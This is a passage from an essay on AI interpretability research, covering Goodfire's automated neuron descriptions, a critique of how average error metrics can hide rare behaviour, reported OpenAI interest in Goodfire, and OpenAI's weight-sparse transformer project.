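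Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, have AI agents write the descriptions and then test whether these predict when a neuron will be active, which is a better check than a researcher's impression. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but judged it against the field's original purpose. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to explain unexpected harmful behaviour, and perhaps to anticipate it in future models. By this standard, the choice of prompts matters a great deal. In one of Goodfire's tests, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's average error by only 2.9 per cent, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large change in rare behaviour. Craven's fidelity scores had the same weakness, because they also depended on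 the inputs he tested.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Commercial interest makes the research more likely to get funding, which rule extraction often lacked, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis still needs to be tested.

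In a post about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI researchers say they aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which they think could help develop a general theory of how such models work. They concede that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. But they hope that explaining one modest model completely would teach researchers enough to understand larger models that they cannot explain in full.
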